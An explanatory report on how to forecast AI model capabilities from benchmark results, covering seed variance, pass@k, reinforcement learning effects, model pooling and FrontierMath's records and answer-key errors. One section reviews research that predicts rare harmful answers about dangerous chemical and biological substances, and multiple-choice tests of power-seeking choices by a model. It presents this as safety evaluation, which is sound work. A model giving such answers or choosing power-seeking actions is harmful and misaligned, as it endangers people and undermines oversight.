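Less noise helps only if the underlying trend is predictable. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined 46 tasks from an earlier set of training experiments. A common forecasting method assumes that the score y depends on the loss x in the form

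y = a × exp(c × x) + b

where the forecaster fits a, b and c to small models. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, followed such a curve closely. On the others, scores fell as models improved, went down and then up, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear line or had no trend at all.

Averaging over seeds or checkpoints could make some of the noisy tasks easier to forecast. It wouldn't help predict a sudden jump, because the small models' average would stay near the guessing level before the jump. The best of many seeds might give an earlier sign of the jump, as it did in the addition experiment. On tasks where larger models do worse, using the best small model would make the forecast an even larger overestimate. Some of the down-and-up curves may, like the one for counting, come from changes in the share of successful seeds, but confirming that for these 46 tasks would take many more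 seeds.

The shape of a curve can also depend on the experiment. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice benchmark, improved smoothly in one group's models and went up and down in the other's. The groups' models differed in design, and their versions of the benchmark had different numbers of answer choices. Forecasters therefore have to check the trend in the same setting as the forecast, whichever statistic they use.

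These findings are compatible with the 80% from *DataDecide*. Choosing between two text collections only requires knowing which is better, whereas predicting that a large model will score 62% also requires the right curve.

### The best settings are a different kind of best

Training also depends on settings that the developer chooses, called hyperparameters, such as the size of each adjustment to the model, and a poor choice can ruin a run. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried many random combinations of these settings at each of several small model sizes. They used the best results to predict the loss of larger models, up to 268 million parameters. With 4 combinations per size they saw no usable trend, and with 16 they still couldn't estimate it reliably. With 64 the trend was visible but extrapolated poorly, and it was accurate only with 256.

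Small models are harder to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Someone who tries four random combinations therefore has a 28% chance of getting that close with the smaller model and a 73% chance with the larger one. The small model will tend to look worse than it could be, which distorts the slope of the trend. The best result is therefore the better basis for a forecast here, provided that the search at each size was thorough enough.

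This is consistent with the advantage of averaging over seeds, because a developer can search for good settings again at the next size, and usually will, but can't carry a lucky seed from a small model to a large one. It makes sense to take the best result over what developers control and to average over luck. Lourie and colleagues found that, even with the best settings, predictions from separate samples of 128 runs per size agreed near the data but diverged widely further from it. Their forecasts are also of loss, so they don't show which skills the larger model will have.

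Researchers have known for years that the best of many training runs is hard to interpret. *Show Your Work* (Dodge and colleagues, 2019) proposed that researchers report the expected score of the best model as a function of the number of settings tried, so that readers can see how much of the score came from a longer search. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) showed that this estimate is biased and tends to be too low, and derived an unbiased one. Around the same time, other researchers found that both the starting values and the order of the data made language models differ from seed to seed.

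### How far the evidence reaches

*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average benchmark scores of 54.0, 54.3 and 54.5 for three seeds of a model with 3 billion parameters. In *ReScraper* (2026), which compares two ways of cleaning web text, the worst of five seeds for one method beat the best of five for the other, so the average and the best seed favor the same method.

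Fine-tuning, which is additional training of a finished model on a narrower set of examples, can be less stable. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated the same fine-tuning with different seeds. The spread in scores was about twice the 3.4-point margin of error from testing on a limited number of questions. A forecaster who looked only at that margin would have been far too confident.

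Nearly all of this evidence comes from small models because large ones are expensive to train. *Small-Scale Experiments* calculates that one run of a model with 1 billion parameters costs as much as 65,536 runs of a model with 4 million. *ReScraper* measured seed variation only at its smallest model size, 400 million parameters, and the 3-billion-parameter study repeated only one of its configurations. Frontier models cost far more, and developers usually train each one once, so nobody has observed how much their abilities would change with another seed.

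Larger models were more reliable at the simple tasks in several of these experiments, but luck may still matter at the frontier. Forecasts are mostly about skills that the best models are only beginning to learn, and in small models such skills varied most between seeds. If a new skill appeared in 40% of training runs at a given size, one developer's model would probably lack it. If five developers each trained one model with the same independent chance, there would be a 92% chance that at least one model had it, so the best result would depend partly on the number of developers.

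## Repeated runs of the same model

A trained model has fixed parameters, but its results still vary between runs. Repeated runs show how much of a score comes from luck. They also reveal tasks that the model solves only occasionally, which some forecasters expect later models to solve routinely.

### How much single-run scores vary

Bjarnason and colleagues measured this variation on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They tested three openly available models: Qwen3-32B, a medium-sized general model; DeepSWE-preview, the same model with further training in programming; and Devstral-2, a larger programming model. They ran each model in two harnesses, a minimal one called nano-agent and a fuller one called R2E-Gym, and at two temperatures, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into choosing each word. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all the tasks, for a total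 of 60,000 attempts.

Within each combination, the highest and lowest of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points. Devstral-2 in nano-agent at temperature zero had the widest range, from 60.6% to 66.6%, with an average of 63.8%. In theory, a model at temperature zero always writes the same text, but rounding errors and the way a server groups requests cause small differences, which then grow. On one task, two runs of Qwen3-32B were identical for the first 93 tokens (words or parts of words). Then one run searched a single file and failed to fix the bug, while the other searched a whole directory and fixed it.

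At the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, a researcher needs about 9 runs per model for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points. Detecting a 1-point difference takes 36 runs, and a 5-point difference takes two.

Run noise affects a trend less when the trend covers more models. Suppose one new model comes out each month and a forecaster fits a straight line to the models' single-run scores. If the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, run noise alone gives the slope a standard error of about 8 points a year with four models and 1.5 points a year with twelve. If the true rise is 20 points a year, single runs are good enough to measure the yearly trend but not to show whether progress sped up last quarter.

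With the same noise, the best of ten runs is on average 2.3 points above the mean. If developers first publish single runs and later publish the best of ten, the chart will overstate progress by an average of 2.3 points.

Choosing the best attempt on each task makes a much larger difference than choosing the best whole run. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym had a pass@1 of 34.4%, and the best of its ten runs scored 37.0%. With five attempts per task, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once (pass@5) and 15.5% every time (pass^5). The largest gain from five attempts was 24.9 points, for Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym. Bjarnason and colleagues describe this figure in their introduction as the gap between best-case and worst-case performance, but their results show that it is the difference between pass@1 and pass@5. The gap between pass@5 and pass^5 is wider, at 37.4 points for DeepSWE-preview.

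The harness, meaning the software around the model, mattered about as much as the retries. Devstral-2 reached about 60% with five attempts in R2E-Gym and about 64% with a single attempt in nano-agent. A better harness may therefore make some occasional successes routine, although the tasks solved in the two harnesses may differ.

### How pass@k grows with the number of attempts

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown and colleagues let models attempt the same problems many times. According to *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), they found that success followed a power law in the number of attempts k:

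−log(pass@k) ≈ a × k^(−b)

The constants a and b come from fitting the curve to the data. When pass@k is high, the left side is close to the share of tasks still unsolved, so every tenfold increase in attempts cuts that share by about the same percentage.

The power law is surprising because the chance that every attempt at a single task fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, k, much faster than a power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* traces the power law to the mix of tasks. The model solves the easier tasks within a few attempts, so most of the tasks left have tiny success rates. If the distribution of success rates across tasks follows a power law near zero, the average failure rate also falls as a power law in k.

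In a hypothetical example, a model has a pass@1 of 10% on two benchmarks. On the first, it has a 10% chance of solving each task. On the second, its success rates follow a Beta(0.2, 1.8) distribution, so they are near zero on most tasks and much higher on a few.

| Attempts per task | pass@k, equal success rates | pass@k, mostly near zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 34% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 57% |
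| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 73% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 83% |

Ten attempts per task are enough to tell the two benchmarks apart. But predicting the result of 10,000 attempts requires knowing how many tasks have success rates near zero, and a small sample contains the fewest successes on those tasks.

In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) looked for a better way to predict pass@k at large k. The usual method is to measure pass@k for small values of k, plot the results on logarithmic axes and extend a straight line. But the values for different k come from the same attempts, so they aren't independent, and the results may follow a power law only at large k. For example, suppose the share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts is 0.8/k + 0.1/k^0.1. The first term dominates at very small k but soon becomes negligible. A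 line through the results for one and ten attempts predicts that 0.5% of tasks will remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts, but the correct figure is 5%.

Kazdan and colleagues instead assume that the tasks' success rates follow a beta distribution. They find the one that makes the observed numbers of successes most likely and calculate pass@k from it. They also make more attempts on the hardest tasks, because it hardly matters for pass@1,000 whether an easy task has a success rate of 25% or 75%. To test the method, they compared its forecasts with pass@k measured from 10,000 attempts per problem. Each forecasting method had a budget of 10,000 attempts for the whole set. Their predictions were at least as accurate as those of the older methods for every model, value of k and budget they tried.

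The method assumes that attempts are independent and that every task has a success rate above zero. The predicted pass@k therefore approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows, even for a model that can never solve half the tasks, so the forecaster has to decide how many attempts are realistic. The prediction also applies only to the same model with more attempts. It helps estimate what a determined user could get from today's model, but forecasting the next model requires a further assumption about training.

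### Forecasting rare behaviour from the extremes

Developers face a similar problem with harmful behaviour. They may test a model on 1,000 requests before release, but users will send it millions, and one harmful answer could be serious. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to use a small sample of requests to predict the worst case in a large set.

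The researchers first estimate, for each test request, the probability p that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This is an average over the answers the model might give. They then keep only the ten requests with the highest probabilities and convert each p into a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, implies that for many distributions the highest scores lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the share of requests that score higher. They fit that line and extend it. To predict the worst of 100,000 requests, they read off the score that only one request in 100,000 should exceed.

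Jones and colleagues also compared the two bases directly. As an alternative, they fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the test requests, using the mean and standard deviation, and calculated the maximum from that curve. In the main tests, they used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances to predict results for sets of mostly 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The errors in this table are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

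| Forecast | From the ten highest scores | From the mean and spread of all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Error for the highest probability in the larger set | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of those forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Error for the frequency of high-risk requests | 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Error for the chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 test requests | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The extremes were a better basis for forecasting every quantity in the table, and the average was more likely to give false reassurance. But an error of 1.7 still means the forecast was typically wrong by a factor of about 50. Larger samples helped, and when the researchers used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

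Most of these results are for the probability of one exact sentence or keyword, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller test with full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest probability would exceed 50%. In another test, the model chose between harmless and power-seeking actions in multiple-choice questions. The extremes again gave better forecasts for individual questions, but the two methods had similar errors when researchers combined ten questions into one measure.

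The longest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many requests as the sample. Nobody has checked whether the line stays straight out to billions of requests. A line through ten points also depends heavily on which requests were in the sample. The method assumes that later requests will resemble the test requests, but real attackers change their approach when it fails.

### Does training make occasional success routine?

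A forecast about the next model depends mainly on whether training makes rare successes common. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which developers use to improve models at mathematics and programming, should do roughly that. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training raises the probability of the kinds of answers that passed. If this worked perfectly, the pass@k of the model before training (the base model) would predict its pass@1 afterwards.

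Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after such training. For one experiment they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH. They then tested it on those problems, on 821 problems they had held back, and on MATH500, a separate and easier set:

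| Problems | Base pass@1 | Base pass@256 | Trained pass@1 | Trained pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH, used in training | 9.9% | 67.2% | 42.5% | 64.3% |
| Omni-MATH, held back | 10.2% | 69.1% | 28.3% | 63.9% |
| MATH500 | 34.5% | 96.2% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Neither base-model figure was a good forecast of the trained model's pass@1. On the held-back Omni-MATH problems, the base pass@1 was 18 points too low and the base pass@256 was 41 points too high. The base pass@1 was the worse forecast on MATH500, where it was 42 points too low and the base pass@256 was 20 points too high. Part of the gain on MATH500 may have come from learning to present answers properly, because the base models often wrote badly formatted or nonsensical responses.

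Longer training mostly improved results on the problems the model trained on. Between an early checkpoint and the final one, pass@1 rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems but only from 25.1% to 28.3% on the held-out ones. With all six training algorithms tested, pass@1 on the held-out problems remained more than 40 percentage points below the base model's pass@256. Occasional successes became more common, but a forecaster who expected all of them to become routine would have been far too optimistic.

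Yue and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that this training doesn't enable models to solve new problems and often reduces the range they can solve. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion on six mathematics benchmarks, allowing up to 128 or 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts increased. On one benchmark, the largest base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. The researchers found the same pattern in programming and in problems with pictures.

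The lists of solved problems support this claim. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the base model did not solve.

But the comparison of six algorithms is less clear. At that fairly early stage of training, three of them had a higher pass@256 than the base model on the held-back problems, by at most 0.6 points, or about five problems. It seems safer to conclude that the range of solvable problems barely changed at first and then narrowed as training went on.

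Lucky guesses could also inflate the base model's results. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the hardest AIME problems it had answered correctly. Leaving aside one unclear case, they found at least one valid solution for five out of six problems. Guessing explains some of the successes, but probably not most. It is also a poor explanation for the programming results, because a program has to pass all its tests.

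*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite view, that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base model if the training follows a planned sequence of problems, or curriculum. Yue and colleagues had found that pass@128 improved slightly when the model made 32 attempts per problem during training instead of 8, and they didn't rule out that much more training could overtake the base model. They also found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, did raise pass@k above the base model's curve.

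The dispute is hard to settle by counting successes. If a base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts on average, 1,024 attempts will all fail about 90% of the time. A success after training would then look like a new ability, even if training had only made a rare success more common. Forecasters can partly avoid this dispute, because they would hardly ever see such a rare success in the repeated runs they have. Under either explanation, a later model can solve problems on which its predecessor recorded no success, so the share of problems a model solves at least once isn't a firm upper limit for its successors. However, this evidence comes from fairly small open models, and successive frontier models differ in much more than one round of reinforcement learning.

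### Pooling the results of many models

Pooling attempts by different models gives still higher figures. In the trials of Fowler and colleagues, the average accuracy over the 16 benchmarks rose with each wider choice of models and attempts:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One model for the whole benchmark, the best on average | 82.4% |
| The best model for each question, chosen in advance | 88.8% |
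| Any success among one attempt by every model | 91.7% |
| Any success among ten attempts by every model | 95.2% |

The reported cuts in errors, 54% for the second row of the table and 82% for the last, are relative to the first row. Each is an average of 16 separate percentages, so benchmarks with few errors left have a large effect. Choosing the best model for each question raises accuracy on a set of C++ problems from 95.1% to 99.3%, an 86% cut in errors. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a much harder set of command-line tasks, it raises accuracy from 40.8% to 49.0%, a 14% cut. Calculating the cuts for the two rows from the table's average accuracies instead gives 36% and 73%.

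Fowler and colleagues describe their comparison as cost-matched, but the attempts behind the 82% figure cost about 55 times as much as using the single best model ($9.34 per question instead of $0.17).

Single runs of single models therefore understate what the existing models could do together. Careless pooling has the opposite fault, because of the winner's curse. To correct for this, the researchers calculate the pooled accuracy with different numbers of runs per model. The estimate falls as the number of runs grows, and in the simplest version they fit this curve:

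estimated accuracy = α + β / G^λ

G is the number of runs, and α is the level the curve would reach with infinitely many runs, which they take as the true accuracy. In their simulations, this simple curve fitted well only with about 50 runs or more, so with ten runs they used a more flexible version. They compared the results with those of a second statistical model, which estimates how difficult each question is and how good each AI model is at each topic.

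The correction lowered average accuracy only slightly, from 89.4% to 88.8%, but on BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, average accuracy fell from 53.6% to 49.1%. Ten runs had already removed much of the luck. A forecaster who pools one run from each of many models should expect a larger bias and won't have the repeated runs needed to estimate it.

The corrected 88.8% estimates what someone could achieve now if they always knew which model to ask. Using it to forecast the next single model's result would require evidence that one model later combines the strengths of its predecessors, and Fowler and colleagues don't test this.

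### How much effort one run includes

The results of repeated runs also depend on how much work a model can do in each run. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, let models use much more compute than usual. The main experiment covered six Anthropic and OpenAI models released between May 2025 and March 2026, with ten runs per task. In half of the runs, the model was told whether each answer it submitted was correct.

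Models could submit many answers in one run, and the researchers counted the run as a success if any answer was correct. The scores therefore average the best answer from each run. In the runs without feedback, counting only the first or last answer lowered the scores on most benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Usual budget in tokens | Larger budget in tokens | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
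| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software tasks) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gain varied greatly between models. The two oldest models stopped improving early as the budget grew, while most of the newer ones kept improving. If this holds more widely, a trend measured at a small fixed budget will understate progress, because it leaves out newer models' growing ability to use a large one. A forecaster can check for this by plotting the trend at several budgets.

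The study also bears on whether occasional success becomes routine. The researchers counted a task as within a model's reach if it succeeded in at least two runs. Newer models had more tasks within reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis, including a set of hacking tasks. On five of the six, they also solved the tasks within their reach more consistently. Princeton's *Key Findings*, however, report that the overall reliability of AI agents improved only slightly over 24 months, and barely at all on open-ended tasks, while accuracy rose steadily.

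Both findings can be true. The AI Security Institute measures the success rate on tasks a model can already do, given a large budget and many chances to submit an answer. The Princeton study also measures whether agents take the same steps each time, whether they can predict their own failures and whether rewording the instructions changes the result. A model can improve a great deal on the first measure and still be too unpredictable to work without supervision. Forecasts of reliable performance should extrapolate pass^k or a similar measure directly, because reliability may rise more slowly than pass@1.

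The gap between one attempt and several also changes as models improve. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* compared one long run with ten runs a tenth as long, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. The ten short runs raised the average score from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 62.5% to 65.3% on FrontierMath. On all five benchmarks, newer models tended to gain less from splitting one long run into ten short ones. Three of these newer models did worse on FrontierMath with the short runs than with the long one.

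With only six models, the size of this decline is uncertain. But it suggests that forecasters shouldn't assume newer models will gain as many points from repeated attempts as older ones did. If the gain keeps shrinking, a forecast based on that assumption will be too high, even if its estimate of single-run performance is right.

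## FrontierMath: do problems solved once become problems solved reliably?

FrontierMath gives some direct evidence on a question the studies of repeated runs left open, which is whether a frontier developer's next model will routinely solve what today's models solve only occasionally. Epoch AI recorded which problems any model had ever solved, then tested several newer generations on the same problems. Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 contains research-level problems that can take an expert weeks. In October 2025, the private test sets had 290 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 48 in Tier 4.

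Most FrontierMath answers are large whole numbers or complicated exact expressions. A program can check them and a model has almost no chance of guessing them, so a single success is good evidence of ability. A failure was weaker evidence of inability than it seemed in 2025, because a large share of the problems contained errors.

### How Epoch AI estimated a ceiling of 70%

Epoch AI ran GPT-5 32 times on Tiers 1–3, with ten times the usual limit on tokens, and counted the problems it solved at least once:

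| Runs | Problems solved at least once | Share of 290 | Gain from doubling the runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 29% | |
| 2 | 101 | 35% | 5.4 points |
| 4 | 114 | 39% | 4.5 points |
| 8 | 123 | 43% | 3.3 points |
| 16 | 130 | 45% | 2.1 points |
| 32 | 134 | 46% | 1.5 points |

Each doubling of the number of runs added about 1 point less than the one before. If that continued, going from 32 runs to 64 would add another 0.5 points, and further runs would add nothing. Epoch AI allowed for gains continuing longer than that and estimated that GPT-5's ceiling was below 50%. It also acknowledged that a curve with no ceiling could look like this if it grew slowly enough.

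As a check, the institute picked ten problems that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each. It solved none. This rules out GPT-5 being able to solve a large share of the never-solved problems with more attempts, but a sample of ten can easily miss a moderate share. If 26% of those problems were solvable within 100 attempts, a random draw of ten would still contain none of them about 5% of the time.

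ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that can search the web, went from 27% with one run to 49% with 16. Its gains also shrank by about 1 point per doubling, from 6.9 points to 4.0, so about 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 points were still to come. Epoch AI then added up what all the models of the day might solve with unlimited runs:

| Source of solved problems | Points | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Already solved by some model | 57 | 57% |
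| More runs of GPT-5 | 1 | 58% |
| More runs of ChatGPT Agent | 6 | 64% |
| More runs of every other model | 6 | 70% |

The last row is a guess that the other models have as much room for improvement as ChatGPT Agent. Adding the rows also assumes that no problem appears in more than one of them, which pushes the estimate up, so Epoch AI described the ceiling as below 70%. It attributed 10 points of the remaining 30 to faulty problems. This figure was intended to be cautious, since Epoch AI had originally estimated an error rate of 7% and knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems. The other 20% seemed to be beyond the models of 2025.

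The 57% of problems solved at least once amounts to 165 problems, of which 140 were solved in at least two of the six groups of runs that Epoch AI pooled. The 32 runs of GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other group solved. The 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent solved 14 such problems, probably because some problems require adapting obscure results that a web search can find. Adding a new tool therefore raised the share of problems ever solved more than dozens of repeated runs with the old tools did.

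Epoch AI considered this share forward-looking because it expected later models to solve the same problems more reliably. It proposed testing this when a later model sets a record, by measuring how much of the gain comes from problems earlier models had already solved, which would reflect better reliability, and how much comes from problems no model had solved before.

### Four records on Tier 4

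Tier 4 allows that test. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, an October 2025 comparison of three expensive models, GPT-5 Pro set a record by solving 6 of the 48 problems (13%). By then, AI models had solved nine of the problems at least once. Google's Gemini 3 Pro later raised the record to 19%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. GPT-5.2 Pro reached 31% in January 2026 (Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38% (Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a collection of scores, lists 39.6% for GPT-5.5 Pro in April but doesn't record who ran the test.

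| Problems ever solved, at the last count | Next record run | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 48 (19%) | Gemini 3 Pro: 9 (19%) | 0 |
| 13 of 48 (27%) | GPT-5.2 Pro: 15 (31%) | +2 |
| 17 of 48 (35%) | GPT-5.4 Pro: 18 (38%) | +1 |
| 20 of 48 (42%) | GPT-5.5 Pro: 19 (40%) | −1 |

The left column shows the best result on each problem across all recorded runs, and the middle column shows a single run by the best model. Epoch AI published the counts but didn't pair them this way, and four pairs is a very small sample. Still, the share of problems ever solved differed from the next record by only one problem on average, or about 2 percentage points.

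Simpler forecasts were less accurate than those based on the share of problems ever solved. Assuming that each record would stand would have produced an average error of 3.3 problems. Assuming that each new record would bring the same gain as the last allows forecasts only for the last three rows, with an average error of 2.7 problems, compared with 1.3 for the share ever solved on the same rows. None of these methods predicts when the next record will be set.

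Some of the close agreement must be luck. Epoch AI tested GPT-5 Pro on the ChatGPT website and in its own harness, and the model solved six problems each time, but only four were the same. The test conditions also differed between rows. Epoch AI ran GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the website because of technical trouble with its usual harness. For Gemini 3 Pro, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists three problems that counted as failures only because the connection to the model kept breaking down. If the model had solved all three, the first difference would have been +3.

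Another possible record, from Google's AI co-mathematician, fits less well. The system scored 48% in May, or 23 problems, according to *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the consultancy Digital Applied that compiles scores from several sources. That is three more than the 20 problems solved by the time of GPT-5.4, but the system ran without the computing limits that applied to the other models.

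### Old problems and new ones

Results on individual problems are more informative than the totals. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of the 13 problems that some model had solved before (85%), and 4 of the other 35 (11%). The split for GPT-5.4 Pro follows from Epoch AI's counts. The number of problems that at least one model had solved reached 20 after two first-time successes, one by GPT-5.4 Pro and one by the standard GPT-5.4 during ten extra runs. So 18 problems had been solved beforehand, one more than in January, and GPT-5.4 Pro solved 17 of them.

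This strongly supports half of Epoch AI's argument. Within months, the best model could usually solve problems in a single run that some model had solved once before. But the evidence is about the problems as a group, because Epoch AI didn't repeat these Pro runs to measure how reliably the model solves each one.

Better reliability accounted for only part of the progress. GPT-5.2 Pro solved six more problems than Gemini 3 Pro. The nine that Gemini 3 Pro solved were all among the 13 that some model had already solved, so GPT-5.2 Pro gained two problems from that group and four that no model had solved. GPT-5.4 Pro then gained three more, one of them new. Across the two records, five of the nine extra problems were new. The share of problems ever solved came close to the new models' totals because their failures on old problems roughly offset their successes on new ones, which isn't guaranteed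 to happen.

Some of the successes also required less mathematical insight than the problem writers intended. GPT-5.4 Pro apparently found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the work on its new problem. Jay Pantone, who wrote two of the problems, told Epoch AI that the models' valid solutions used numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended. But when GPT-5.2 Pro solved a problem by Joel Hass, he suggested a harder version, and the model solved that too.

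Leaked answers are an unlikely explanation for the trend. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has the solutions to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems, while Epoch AI withholds the other 20. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% of the problems OpenAI had and 50% of the withheld ones. GPT-5.4 Pro also did better on the withheld problems in Tier 4. In Tiers 1–3 it did somewhat worse on them, solving 42% of the withheld problems and 52% of the others, but Epoch AI found neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences statistically significant.

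### Why the same forecast was too high on Tiers 1–3

On Tiers 1–3, the share of problems solved at least once was a poor forecast of the next models' scores. That share was 57% in October 2025, but Gemini 3 Pro then scored 38% and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50%. Using the share to forecast the next record would have worked on Tier 4.

The number of runs probably explains much of this. The 57% came from 127 runs, including 32 of GPT-5, 20 of o4-mini and 16 of ChatGPT Agent. More runs can only raise the share of problems solved at least once, even if no new model comes out. A forecaster using GPT-5 alone would have started from 29% with one run, 39% with four and 46% with 32. There is no standard number of runs at which this share equals the next model's score, and on Tier 4 the number used happened to be about right.

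The list of solved problems is a safer basis for a forecast than the percentage solved. On Tier 4, a new record holder solved most of the problems on the list plus a few others. A forecaster can estimate the two rates separately, for example 90% of the old problems and 10% of the rest, and add up the expected successes. With 20 of 48 problems already solved, that gives 18 + 2.8, or about 21. But the rates have to come from a list built with a similar number of runs, because a list built with more runs will include more problems that a model solved by luck.

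### The errors in the test

While testing GPT-5.2 Pro in January 2026, Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems. In one, the grading program had rejected correct answers from GPT-5 Pro and several versions of GPT-5.2. The other had a mistake in the question. At about the same time, Epoch AI found that one of the public sample problems was misstated and that several models had correctly solved it as written.

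On 11 May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags seemed valid. The corrected version came out on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, it corrects 123 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 12 in Tier 4, and drops 5 from Tiers 1–3 and 7 from Tier 4. Altogether, 42% of the original problems needed correction or removal.

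A wrong answer key can produce the same pattern that Epoch AI had interpreted as a limit on ability. If a model solves a problem correctly every time but the key contains a different number, the model is marked wrong on every attempt, from the first to the 132nd. In the table of GPT-5's results, this problem looks the same as one that GPT-5 cannot solve. Shrinking gains from each doubling of attempts show that the remaining problems are almost never marked correct, but they don't show why.

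Epoch AI's ceiling of 70% excluded 30% of the problems, from which it subtracted 10 points for errors, leaving 20% out of reach. If the later error rate is right and a third of the problems had fatal errors, the same subtraction leaves nothing, and no model could have scored more than about 67% except by making the same mistakes as the answer key.

Excluding the faulty third of the 290 problems leaves about 193 sound ones, which also raises the share ever solved. If all 165 solved problems were sound, models had solved 85% of the sound ones by October 2025. If 20 of the 165 were faulty problems on which a model received credit anyway, the share was 75%. Both figures are well above the published 57%.

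Scores of the same models on both versions show the effect more directly:

| Model | Problems | Old version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | Tier 4 | 13% | 20% |
| GPT-5.5 | Tier 4 | 35% | 73% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | Tier 4 | 40% | 78% |
| AI co-mathematician | Tier 4 | 48% | 76% |
| GPT-5 | Tiers 1–3 | 29% | probably 55% |

The corrected figure for GPT-5 Pro is from Epoch AI's comparison page, *GPT-5 Pro*. The 55% for GPT-5 is from the same page, in a row that appears to be for the corrected Tiers 1–3. If so, GPT-5's single score is higher than Epoch AI had thought it could reach with any number of runs. The corrected figures in the three middle rows are less certain, because they have margins of about 7 points and Digital Applied took them from LM Council, a secondary leaderboard. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*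 gives a similar figure for GPT-5.5, about 75%.

Dropping the worst problems can explain only a little of GPT-5.5's improvement. It had solved 17 of 48 problems (35%), and if all 17 were among the 41 that remain, its score would rise only to 41%. The rest of the rise to 73% must come mostly from the corrected problems and partly from chance variation between runs.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the models' ranking stayed similar on the corrected version of FrontierMath. But between GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.5, Tier 4 scores rose by 53 points on the corrected version, compared with 22 on the old one. Correcting a problem helps only a model that can solve it, so the stronger model gained far more. A forecaster who extrapolated from the old scores would have started too low and predicted much too slow a rise.

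For the four Tier 4 records, the share of problems ever solved was a good forecast of the next score on the faulty test, but a bad forecast of how many valid problems the next model could solve, because the test's errors lowered both the share and the score. By April, models had solved 42% of the old problems at least once, while GPT-5.5 Pro later solved 78% of the corrected ones.

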